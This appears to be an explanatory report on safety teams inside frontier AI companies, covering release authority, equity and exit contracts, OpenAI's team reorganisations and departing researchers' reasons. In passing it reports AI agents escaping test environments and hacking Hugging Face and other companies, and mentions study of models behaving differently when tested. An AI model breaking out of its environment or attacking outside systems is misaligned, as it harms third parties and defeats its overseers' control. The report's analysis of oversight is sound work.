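# Safety teams inside frontier AI companies: why staff leave, what they are free to say, and whether self-governance can be trusted

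## What internal safety teams do and how their members are paid

Frontier AI companies, or labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They employ safety researchers mainly to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the company's own models. This is an odd position for a watchdog, because the company hires the safety team's members, sets their budget and pays them partly in its own shares. Governments and the public still rely on these teams because hardly anyone else sees a model before its release.

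Since 2024 many of these researchers have resigned, lost their jobs or moved into research and product groups. Outsiders want to know why they leave, what they may say afterwards, and how far to trust a company that promises to police itself. The answers depend on what the work involves, who can overrule the researchers, and how they are paid.

### The kinds of safety work

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers study, for example, whether a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, and how to detect this when it happens.

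Dangerous-capability testing measures how much harm a model could help someone do or could do on its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two kinds of test. Automated evaluations run on every model the framework covers, while slower "deep dives" can include laboratory studies and attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI still treats each result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

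Other staff build misuse safeguards, which keep customers from using a released model to cause harm. According to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), the company's platform safety teams write the usage policies, monitor how people use the models, act against violators and share what they learn with upstream safety teams.

Policy and preparedness staff decide in advance which capabilities would count as dangerous, write the thresholds, and assemble the evidence for executives. Team names differ between companies and change over time. In May 2024, OpenAI had separate heads of Preparedness, Safety Systems, Alignment Science and Security, and one researcher's project could plausibly fall under two of these teams.

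### Self-governance and the safety framework

Self-governance means a company's own safety rules, bodies and promises, which the company enforces. The main instrument is the safety framework, a published policy in which a company names dangerous capabilities and says what it will do when a model reaches them. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

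Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a current example. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic commits to maintaining protections including classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), access controls, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the defences.

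Alongside this plan, Anthropic published a stricter list of what it thinks the whole industry should do, but it does not promise to follow that list unilaterally. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of development. Before 2026, Anthropic had committed to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did.

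Anthropic was free to rewrite its promise. It has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in choosing the board. OpenAI is also free to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, and was doing so in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

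In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and cover only what companies promise in writing, which may be more or less than what they do. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation.

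### Who can delay a release, and who can block it

OpenAI laid out the sequence in its 2025 framework. Testers run their evaluations and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from several departments. If the model has crossed a "High" threshold, it must have safeguards that reduce the risk enough before release, and staff make the case for them in a Safeguards Report. If it has crossed a "Critical" threshold, it must have safeguards during development as well. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others.

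All of this is advice to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. That person can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The same leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board can reverse leadership's decisions.

Testers can trigger a delay by reporting that a model has crossed a threshold, and unfinished safeguards can prolong it. Alignment researchers mostly supply evidence for other people's reports, and policy and preparedness staff advise. None of these teams can block a release on its own authority. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, prohibits deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI itself decides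 what is acceptable.

Safety requirements can delay training when executives back them. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until the training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This is good evidence that a safety executive can stop work after a public failure, but much weaker evidence that a safety team could have stopped the same work a month earlier.

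On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified safeguards of a matching standard. OpenAI's leadership again decides whether the safeguards suffice. Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It described the most rigorous form of this documentation as an aspiration.

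At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The officer comes closer to holding a veto than any safety employee at OpenAI, although Anthropic's description of the procedure includes no rule for when the two disagree. The decision needs approval from the board and the Trust only when a major part of the case for proceeding is "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to dangers that other companies already create. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, observes that Anthropic can use its regular Risk Reports to signal to the public that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high, even when it decides to proceed.

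Most other companies have put less in writing. Stelling and colleagues could not tell who had the final say or a veto, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

### Why outsiders depend on these staff

Homewood and colleagues describe an information gap between the people who carry out a framework and essentially everyone else, including senior managers, the board and employees on unrelated projects as well as customers and governments. Under the arrangement in OpenAI's 2024 *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the board's safety committee on the evaluations for major releases. If the executives left something out, the staff who ran the tests would be among the few people able to notice.

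In the public history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short during the first year. One round of tests finished three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which may well be right. But outsiders know of the lapses only because Anthropic published them, and had little means of checking its judgement.

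Anthropic builds this dependence into the policy by committing to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. It notes that these employees will be able to object if the public version leaves out too much for a reader to assess the risk.

Outside evaluators narrow the gap somewhat. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire some of the access its own researchers have, including source code, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. By Apollo's account, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Employees who speak in public don't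 need this attestation, but they have to consider their contracts and their shares in the company.

### Equity pay, step by step

Companies usually pay safety researchers as they pay other technical staff, with a salary and equity, meaning shares or share-like units in the company. In an equity grant, the company promises an employee a number of units that she earns in instalments on an agreed schedule. This process is called vesting, and the units she has already earned are her vested equity. Many schedules include a vesting cliff, the minimum time she must stay before any equity vests. A four-year schedule with a one-year cliff is common in the technology industry, though companies vary it.

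Take an invented researcher with 4,800 units on that pattern, or 100 for each month of work. If she leaves after eleven months, she gets nothing. At twelve months 1,200 units vest at once, and another 100 follow every month. If she resigns after thirty months, she keeps 3,000 units and forfeits the remaining 1,800. (Stock options add a step. They give her only the right to buy shares at a fixed price, and many plans allow a leaver just a few months to use it.)

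An employee who has earned her units still has to sell them. Shares in a private company don't trade on an exchange, and its share agreements normally forbid a transfer without the company's consent or give the company the first right to buy. Securities law also restricts resale. So holders wait for a stock-market listing, a takeover or a tender offer, which is an organised sale in which staff may sell shares to investors. The company decides when to hold a tender offer, who may take part and how much each person may sell.

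Suppose the researcher's company holds a tender offer at $200 a unit, with a limit of 1,000 units per person. She sells the maximum and receives $200,000 before tax. Her other 2,000 vested units are worth $400,000, but only on paper. If she leaves and the company excludes former staff from the next sale, she will have no practical way to sell them.

Under its former structure, OpenAI granted staff profit participation units (PPUs) instead of ordinary shares. PPUs gave holders a claim on part of the company's future profits, and staff could sell them for cash in tender offers.

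Unvested and unsold equity can discourage criticism at different times. Unvested units give an employee a reason to stay and to keep on good terms with her managers, but only until she leaves. Vested units that she has not sold can worry her for years afterwards, because their cash value depends on decisions by the company she might want to criticise.

### Confidentiality, non-disparagement and release

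News coverage often runs together three contract terms that do quite different things. An invented sentence illustrates each.

- A confidentiality agreement forbids disclosure of non-public information: "The Employee will not reveal to anyone outside the Company any non-public information about its models, data or plans."
- A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even when the criticism is true and reveals no secret: "The Employee will not make any statement, true or false, that could harm the reputation of the Company or its officers."
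- In a general release a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer: "In return for the payment above, the Employee gives up every claim against the Company that arose before today."

Employees normally sign confidentiality terms when they join, and a former tester who publishes an unreleased model's safety scores breaches them even if the scores are excellent. A non-disparagement clause bars her from saying that the company does not take safety seriously, although that reveals no secret. A release of claims leaves her free to talk but unable to sue over, say, an unfair dismissal. Companies tend to ask for a release when employees leave, often in return for severance pay, and can put a non-disparagement clause in the same document. OpenAI did this in exit papers that also put vested equity at stake. Whistleblower laws override some of these terms.

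Anthropic promises in its policy not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns about the company, and not to stop anyone from disclosing that such a clause exists. The promise about disclosure matters because, when a clause is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a former employee who doesn't criticize the company is content or legally barred from speaking. Confidentiality still applies, so a former employee may be free to state a concern but not to share the test results behind it.

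### The evidence and its weak points

Outsiders piece together what happens inside these teams from nine kinds of evidence.

- Organisational records date the creation, merger or closure of a team, but a company can rename a team without changing its work, or keep the name and move the people.
- Leavers' statements give reasons at first hand, from the minority who chose to speak and within whatever their contracts allowed.
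- Headcounts and retention rates (the share of staff from one date who are still there at a later one) cover the silent majority too, though outsiders often have to build them from incomplete public profiles, and a count contains no motives.
- Leaked exit papers settle what a company asked people to sign, and leave open how many would otherwise have spoken.
- Disclosures that came after a company withdrew its restrictions invite a before-and-after comparison, in which much else changed at the same time.
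- Studies of equity measure the pull of money on behaviour, mostly in other industries and among people with other jobs.
- Case reports of disputed dismissals rest on two interested parties, one of whom holds most of the documents.
- Legal texts and company policies set out an employee's protection on paper, which is a poor guide to whether she would risk her career on it.
- Theoretical models can show when a promise would be credible, given assumptions about what staff want and what they can observe that nobody has tested inside these companies.

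## Organisational records: how safety teams were created, dissolved and merged

OpenAI announced its best-known safety team, Superalignment, in July 2023 and dissolved it ten months later. It has since broken up two smaller teams and put its remaining safety staff under a research executive. Announcements, memos and leaks show fairly well who ran each team and what happened to its members, but much less about why OpenAI made the changes.

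### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

The new team had four years to work out how to keep AI systems much smarter than humans under human control, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Its researchers planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work. They would test their methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected the worst problems. Other staff continued the safety work on existing products such as ChatGPT.

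Superalignment's first leaders were Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, chief scientist and board member, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported Leike as saying that most of the previous alignment team had joined, so Superalignment was partly an existing team that OpenAI had renamed and enlarged.

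The computing pledge was new. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is computing power, mostly time on specialised chips). It promised this to the problem of aligning superintelligence rather than to the Superalignment team. OpenAI called the team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never got anything close to 20%. OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment. One of the sources said that OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

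This makes it harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. At an even 5% a year, the team could have expected only about 4% by the time OpenAI dissolved it, and on the back-loaded schedule less than 2%. OpenAI might therefore have been on schedule even if the team never came near 20% in its ten months.

The refused requests are stronger evidence. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more capacity in between. According to Kahn's sources, executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests even though its budget was far below the promised level. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. A plan to provide most of the computing power late in the pledge period could conceivably explain this too, but OpenAI then closed the team with more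 than three years of the pledge left. The sources were anonymous and may have been making a complaint about resources that is common among teams, but Leike made the same complaint under his own name when he resigned.

Office politics seem to have affected the team's access to computing power more than the pledge did. Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, left the board after Altman's return, and never came back to work. The sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Five thought access got worse after he had gone, while one said it had been bad from the beginning. On either account, the team had no way to make executives keep their public pledge.

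Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's broader research. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came closest to giving a reason in their reply to Leike, where they said they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn read this as a shift from theoretical work on future models to work on models under development.

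### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team worked on how the company and society should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving, partly for more freedom to publish, and that OpenAI was disbanding the team. According to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, the team's economists went to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and the other staff went to teams that Brundage did not name. Meyer does not give the team's size or say whom it reported to. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in the article praised Brundage's plans for independent research but gave no reason for the closure.

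The team's work had been shrinking for some time. Brundage's job once covered safety testing methods and current questions of AI governance, but by the end it covered only superhuman AGI. Meanwhile, OpenAI hired executives with experience in government and politics to run much of its policy work. Meyer suggests that losing the economists may have been the final straw, but he is guessing, because Brundage did not answer his questions. If he is right, the closure completed a transfer of work that had been going on for years.

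Mission Alignment was a smaller team. Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it, and by February 2026 OpenAI had closed it and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist", with the job of studying how the world will change as AI advances. Five months later, he announced that he was leaving the company.

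The team explained OpenAI's mission to employees and the public. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* reports that it was also responsible for keeping the company's internal operations consistent with that mission. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by the Ukrainian site dev.ua called the team a support unit whose work had become part of what the whole company does. The coverage doesn't identify the executive Achiam answered to.

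On this description, Mission Alignment was hardly a safety team, because its members' job was not to find or reduce the dangers of models. This is partly why news counts of OpenAI's lost safety teams are unreliable. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) counts three and leaves out Mission Alignment. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, a report by the Italian news agency Adnkronos, lists Mission Alignment and the same three teams but still gives the total as three.

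### The merger of July 2026

The next reorganisation involved the staff who tested and safeguarded OpenAI's current models. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving. His work covered model alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

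His announcement followed a reorganisation that Maxwell Zeff of Wired reported, citing an internal memo. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who was vice president of research and head of alignment. Her title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under her.

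Chen's reason was that safety work had become harder to coordinate than ever. OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", he wrote, and release cycles had become much shorter. In a statement to Zeff, he added that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. Zeff does not mention any transfers or job losses below the leadership, or say how many people were involved.

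The old arrangement was less independent than it may seem. Stan points out that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. Heidecke left after the merger, but Zeff does not report whether he left because of it.

A further change, still in dispute, came within weeks. It concerned the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The team had already been disrupted once, in April 2025, when its head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down and became an intern in a team applying AI to healthcare. A spokesperson said at the time that OpenAI had consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic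 to run the team.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, relayed that this was part of a wider restructuring. OpenAI denied the report, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

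The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. TNW notes that OpenAI does not deny dividing responsibility by subject among senior staff in existing teams. The dispute is over whether several specialists with one boss still count as a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro stayed and now studies what would happen if AI systems began to improve themselves.

The alignment teams may have fared worse. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports Wired's finding that the staff overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation in August, just as it emerged that those models had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Sandhini Agarwal, another former leader of OpenAI's safety teams, had left in July.

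### Other companies

In November 2023, Meta similarly broke up its Responsible AI team, which worked on harms from the company's AI products, and moved most of the members into its generative AI group. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. The team dealt mainly with problems such as unfair treatment of users, so its closure is weak evidence about how Meta handles catastrophic risk.

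In February 2024 Google DeepMind combined its existing safety teams and a new one for AGI into one organisation, AI Safety and Alignment. Two months later Google moved responsible-AI teams from its general research division into Google DeepMind, because Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, wanted them closer to where the company builds its models. Chen gave much the same reason at OpenAI two years later.

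xAI's reorganisation in February 2026 is harder to interpret. Two co-founders left within 24 hours and at least five other employees announced departures in about a week, CNN reported. Elon Musk said that the company had "reorganized" to speed up growth and had parted with some people as a result. He did not mention safety staff, and xAI did not respond to CNN. The episode shows turmoil at a company whose chatbot had spent weeks producing sexual images of women and children without consent, but not what happened to the people responsible for preventing that.

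Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, announced his resignation the same week. Anthropic told CNN that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. His exit was therefore a change of leader in one research team and does not count as a dissolution.

### Embedded or separate teams

OpenAI has absorbed groups that had nothing to do with safety. It moved its robotics researchers into Mark Chen's research organisation and its robotics engineers into the division under Brockman, according to Sostav's *OpenAI реорганизовала подразделение робототехники и перевела сотрудников в другие отделы*, a Russian report from November 2026. It was cutting costs and concentrating on its main products at the time. These moves make it less likely that OpenAI singled safety out. But the same treatment may do more harm to a safety team than to a robotics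 team, because safety researchers sometimes have to tell the people who train the models to stop, and that is harder when they share those people's targets.

The first argument for absorbing safety teams into the teams that train models is timing. Someone who works beside the people training a model can change its training data or rewards while that is still easy. A separate team is more likely to get the model when it is nearly finished and has a launch date. OpenAI staff had nine days to test GPT-4o for safety before its launch in 2024, according to people who spoke to Fortune.

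Separate teams are also easy to ignore. TNW warns that a company can end up filing warnings with a central risk team instead of acting on them, and says that many security organisations have moved their specialists into engineering teams to avoid this. Superalignment fits this argument well, because executives refused its requests for computing power even though it had its own name, a famous leader and a public pledge.

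OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 is the best evidence for the merged structure, because Glaese was by then responsible for both research and safety. An executive with authority over research can order a pause, whereas the head of a separate safety team would have to persuade someone else to order it. However, the pause followed a public disaster, and TNW notes that OpenAI has not said who decided to slow the next model down, so it is hard to know how much the new structure contributed.

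Critics of absorbing safety teams into research worry most that the two will share targets. In the newsletter *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, aidatumpoint objects that Glaese reports to Chen, the chief research officer. One chain of command is now responsible for both how fast the models improve and how safe they are. Chen's explanation adds to this worry because he presented faster training and shorter release cycles as facts that safety work must adapt to, when a safety team might need to argue that the schedule is too fast.

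Something similar had happened before the merger. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The employees warned that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed. The merger therefore can't have caused this, and having a head of safety outside the new structure did not prevent it.

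Absorption can also leave nobody with the job of objecting. Suppose a cybersecurity specialist finds that a new model can break into company networks, but only with a person guiding it. A self-improvement specialist finds that the same model can work for days without guidance, but only on harmless programming tasks. Each might reasonably report that the model is below the dangerous level in their own subject. Somebody has to ask what the model could do with both abilities at once, and then delay a launch that both specialists' colleagues are working towards. At OpenAI that would presumably be Jain or the Safety Advisory Group. Under the old arrangement, as TNW points out, outsiders could at least name the team responsible for the judgement and hold it to account afterwards.

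The choice between the two designs depends a good deal on why executives fail to act on warnings. If warnings reach them late or in a form they can't use, moving safety staff closer to the work should help. If executives understand a warning and decide that the launch matters more, safety staff need somebody outside the chain of command who can overrule the executives. The evidence from OpenAI leans towards the second explanation, since executives answered the emails about monitoring and repeatedly turned down Superalignment's requests.

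A company could use both designs, with most safety staff inside the model teams and a small independent group able to delay a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group looks a little like that independent group, but it can only advise executives, who also choose its members. Outside evaluators may fill part of the gap because they don't depend on the company for promotion, though they do depend on it for access. Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's, though it told its own employees not to share model designs with them, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

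### Four checks on a merger

When a company says it has integrated its safety staff, four facts help show whether it has in effect dissolved the team: who the team reports to, whether it can stop a release, how much computing power it gets and how many people it has. The public record covers only the first two for OpenAI's July 2026 merger.

A safety team keeps some independence if its head can go directly to the board or reports to someone who isn't judged on how quickly the company releases products. Jain reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen, the head of research. The passages of Chen's memo that Zeff quotes don't give Jain a separate route to the board. The merged structure does badly by this standard, although the previous one may not have been much better. Superalignment had a leader on the board in 2023, but only through Sutskever, and it lost that link when he left the board.

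The merger seems to have had little effect on the safety staff's power to stop a release. The chief executive already made the final decision, so Heidecke's staff had no veto to lose. Glaese's part in the August pause suggests that safety requirements can now hold up training when she supports them, so much depends on one executive's judgement and standing. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that month, and the new version could strengthen or weaken the staff's power to stop a release.

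**Computing budget.** Alignment researchers need chips to run their experiments, so a team can keep its name and staff but lose the ability to do its work. A useful figure would give the share of current capacity that goes to safety research, the period it covers, and what counts as safety. Superalignment's pledge didn't specify nearly all of this. Chen's memo, as Zeff reports it, contains no computing figure, so outsiders can't tell whether safety staff gained or lost capacity in the merger.

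The most useful headcount is the number of people who still spend most of their time on the dangers of the company's models. Payroll numbers can mislead, because Superalignment ceased to exist even though its 25 or so remaining members kept their jobs. OpenAI gave no headcount for the safety teams before or after July 2026. The departures of Heidecke and Agarwal took experience from the top of those teams, but they are little evidence of what happened to the staff below.

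Based on public information, the July merger looks more like integration than the end of Superalignment did. The safety systems group kept its name, its own head and, as far as anyone has reported, its staff. The later division of Preparedness looks less reassuring because it separated the people who had assessed catastrophic risk together. If the safety group's staff or share of computing power has fallen sharply since June 2026, the merger would also look much more like a dissolution.

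## Leavers' statements: the reasons safety researchers give

Memos and announcements show where safety staff went, but seldom why they left. Some leavers have explained their reasons in public letters, posts and essays. The value of these statements as evidence depends on what the writer could see and whether anyone else can check it. Most mix what the writer witnessed with predictions and moral judgements, and journalists tend to quote the judgements.

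Eight statements from 2024 to 2026 cover the main reasons for leaving. Three of the people who made them did not work on an internal safety team. Tom Cunningham was an economist, Zoë Hitzig was a research scientist who had worked partly on how OpenAI priced its models, and Jacob Coxon trained models. Their statements are useful evidence of their companies' priorities, but they know less about how executives treat safety researchers.

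### Resources and priority

Jan Leike, who had co-led Superalignment with Ilya Sutskever, explained his resignation in posts on X in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", Goldman and Kahn reported. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’* quotes him as calling his departure "one of the hardest things I have ever done", because the problem of controlling very capable AI was so urgent.

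Other people could check the complaint about computing power, and it has held up fairly well. Kahn's anonymous sources described the refused requests within days. According to Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker profile of Sam Altman reported that the team received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. That is far below the pledged 20%, but it is consistent with the reading of the pledge that left most of the computing power for the fourth year. The old hardware fits Leike's account better, although any company short of new chips has to assign the old ones to some of its teams.

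In his first reply, on X, Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. He and Greg Brockman then wrote a longer reply that defended OpenAI's record and its approach to testing but gave no figures for computing power.

Leike's broader claim about culture is a judgement. The head of a team that keeps losing arguments about its budget will probably think the company undervalues its work, whether or not that is true. OpenAI spent nine days on safety testing for GPT-4o, which it launched the week he resigned, and that is at least consistent with his claim.

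### Trust in the leadership

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. This is a prediction about how executives will act under pressure, so no document from 2024 can confirm or refute it, though documents and witnesses can show whether he had good reasons for his distrust.

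Others shared Kokotajlo's distrust of Altman. Fortune (2025) noted reports that several executives, including Mira Murati and Sutskever, had questioned Altman's suitability for his job. They worked with Altman directly and presumably saw far more of him than Kokotajlo did. But neither Sutskever nor Murati is neutral, because Sutskever had voted to remove Altman and lost, and Murati later founded a competing company.

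DesPardes' *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded* suggests that safety-minded employees left because they had become more pessimistic about the man in charge of the technology than about the technology itself. This is a more ordinary explanation than the 2024 online rumour that Sutskever left because he had seen something terrifying in the laboratory. Kokotajlo described his colleagues similarly, telling Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that people had been "individually giving up", which suggests private decisions and not an organised protest.

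OpenAI responded to the doubts about Altman by announcing in March 2024 that an outside law firm had reviewed the events around his dismissal and found that his conduct did not require his removal. According to Tech Brew, the investigation produced no written report, which weakens this response because others cannot read the findings.

Altman's own explanation, given to the New Yorker in 2026, was that his "vibes" didn't really fit with much of traditional AI safety, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* recounts. He defended his shifting commitments by saying that the field changes very fast. So Altman and the people who left agree that there was a rift. They disagree about whether changing a commitment shows flexibility or makes the next one worthless, which was a large part of Kokotajlo's worry.

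### Freedom to publish

Miles Brundage gave milder reasons when he left OpenAI in October 2024. In a post, he wrote that he wanted more independence, more time for questions that affect the whole industry, and more freedom to publish. He said OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its researchers' work from so many angles, that he found it hard to write about everything he thought important. He considered some restrictions reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's own, but he wrote that "the constraints have become too much". Meyer reported his departure as the loss of "yet another AI safety expert", which makes it sound more like a protest than Brundage's post does.

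Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either, which became the most quoted part of his post. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and that whether the labs and the world were on track to be ready in time was a separate question. He had been among the first employees to call for Altman's return in November 2023, so he is hard to dismiss as an old opponent.

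Cunningham, who worked on OpenAI's economic research, left in September 2025. In December, Wired reported that he had concluded it was difficult to publish high-quality research there. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Other sources told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about the economic harm AI might do.

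Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo. He denied that hard subjects were off limits, but argued that a company that releases AI has to build solutions as well as describe problems. This is a reasonable position for a business, but it would also give managers a respectable reason to hold back a study that described a problem without offering a solution.

Brundage and Cunningham left a year apart and described much the same obstacle, which makes it one of the better supported complaints. However, they worked on policy and economics, so their accounts are weak evidence that OpenAI also suppresses the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Those results go through a different process and often appear in the company's published safety reports.

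### Advertising

Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in a New York Times essay. She argued that users had given the chatbot an unprecedented "archive of human candor", Tech Brew (2026) reported. They had told it about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they assumed it had nothing to sell them. In her view, advertising would give OpenAI a financial reason to use this material, and nobody has good tools for detecting whether a chatbot is manipulating a person who has confided in it.

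OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and to keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow these rules, but she worried that later ones would not, because the company would by then depend on the revenue. She cited Facebook as a precedent. In its early years it promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, and it later abandoned those promises.

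She did not accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise. An outsider could have made most of her argument from public information, so her inside knowledge adds less than Leike's does. But her prediction is unusually easy to check, because OpenAI put specific rules in writing and anyone can compare them with what the company does in a few years. She was worried about manipulation of users, so her essay is only indirect evidence about how OpenAI handles catastrophic risks.

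### Pressure on values

Mrinank Sharma's letter to his colleagues at Anthropic, from the same week, is much harder to interpret. He later published it under the name mrinank, in *Why I Left Anthropic*. In it he thanked his colleagues, wrote that much at the company had inspired him, and gave 9 February as his last day. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, whether in himself, in society, or in an organisation where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

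The letter does not identify any decision that changed under pressure, or anyone who applied that pressure. It is more specific about his achievements, which included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. Its most widely quoted sentence, "The world is in peril", referred to a whole series of connected crises, of which AI was one. Gizmodo followed his footnote about these crises to a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism" but found little clarification there.

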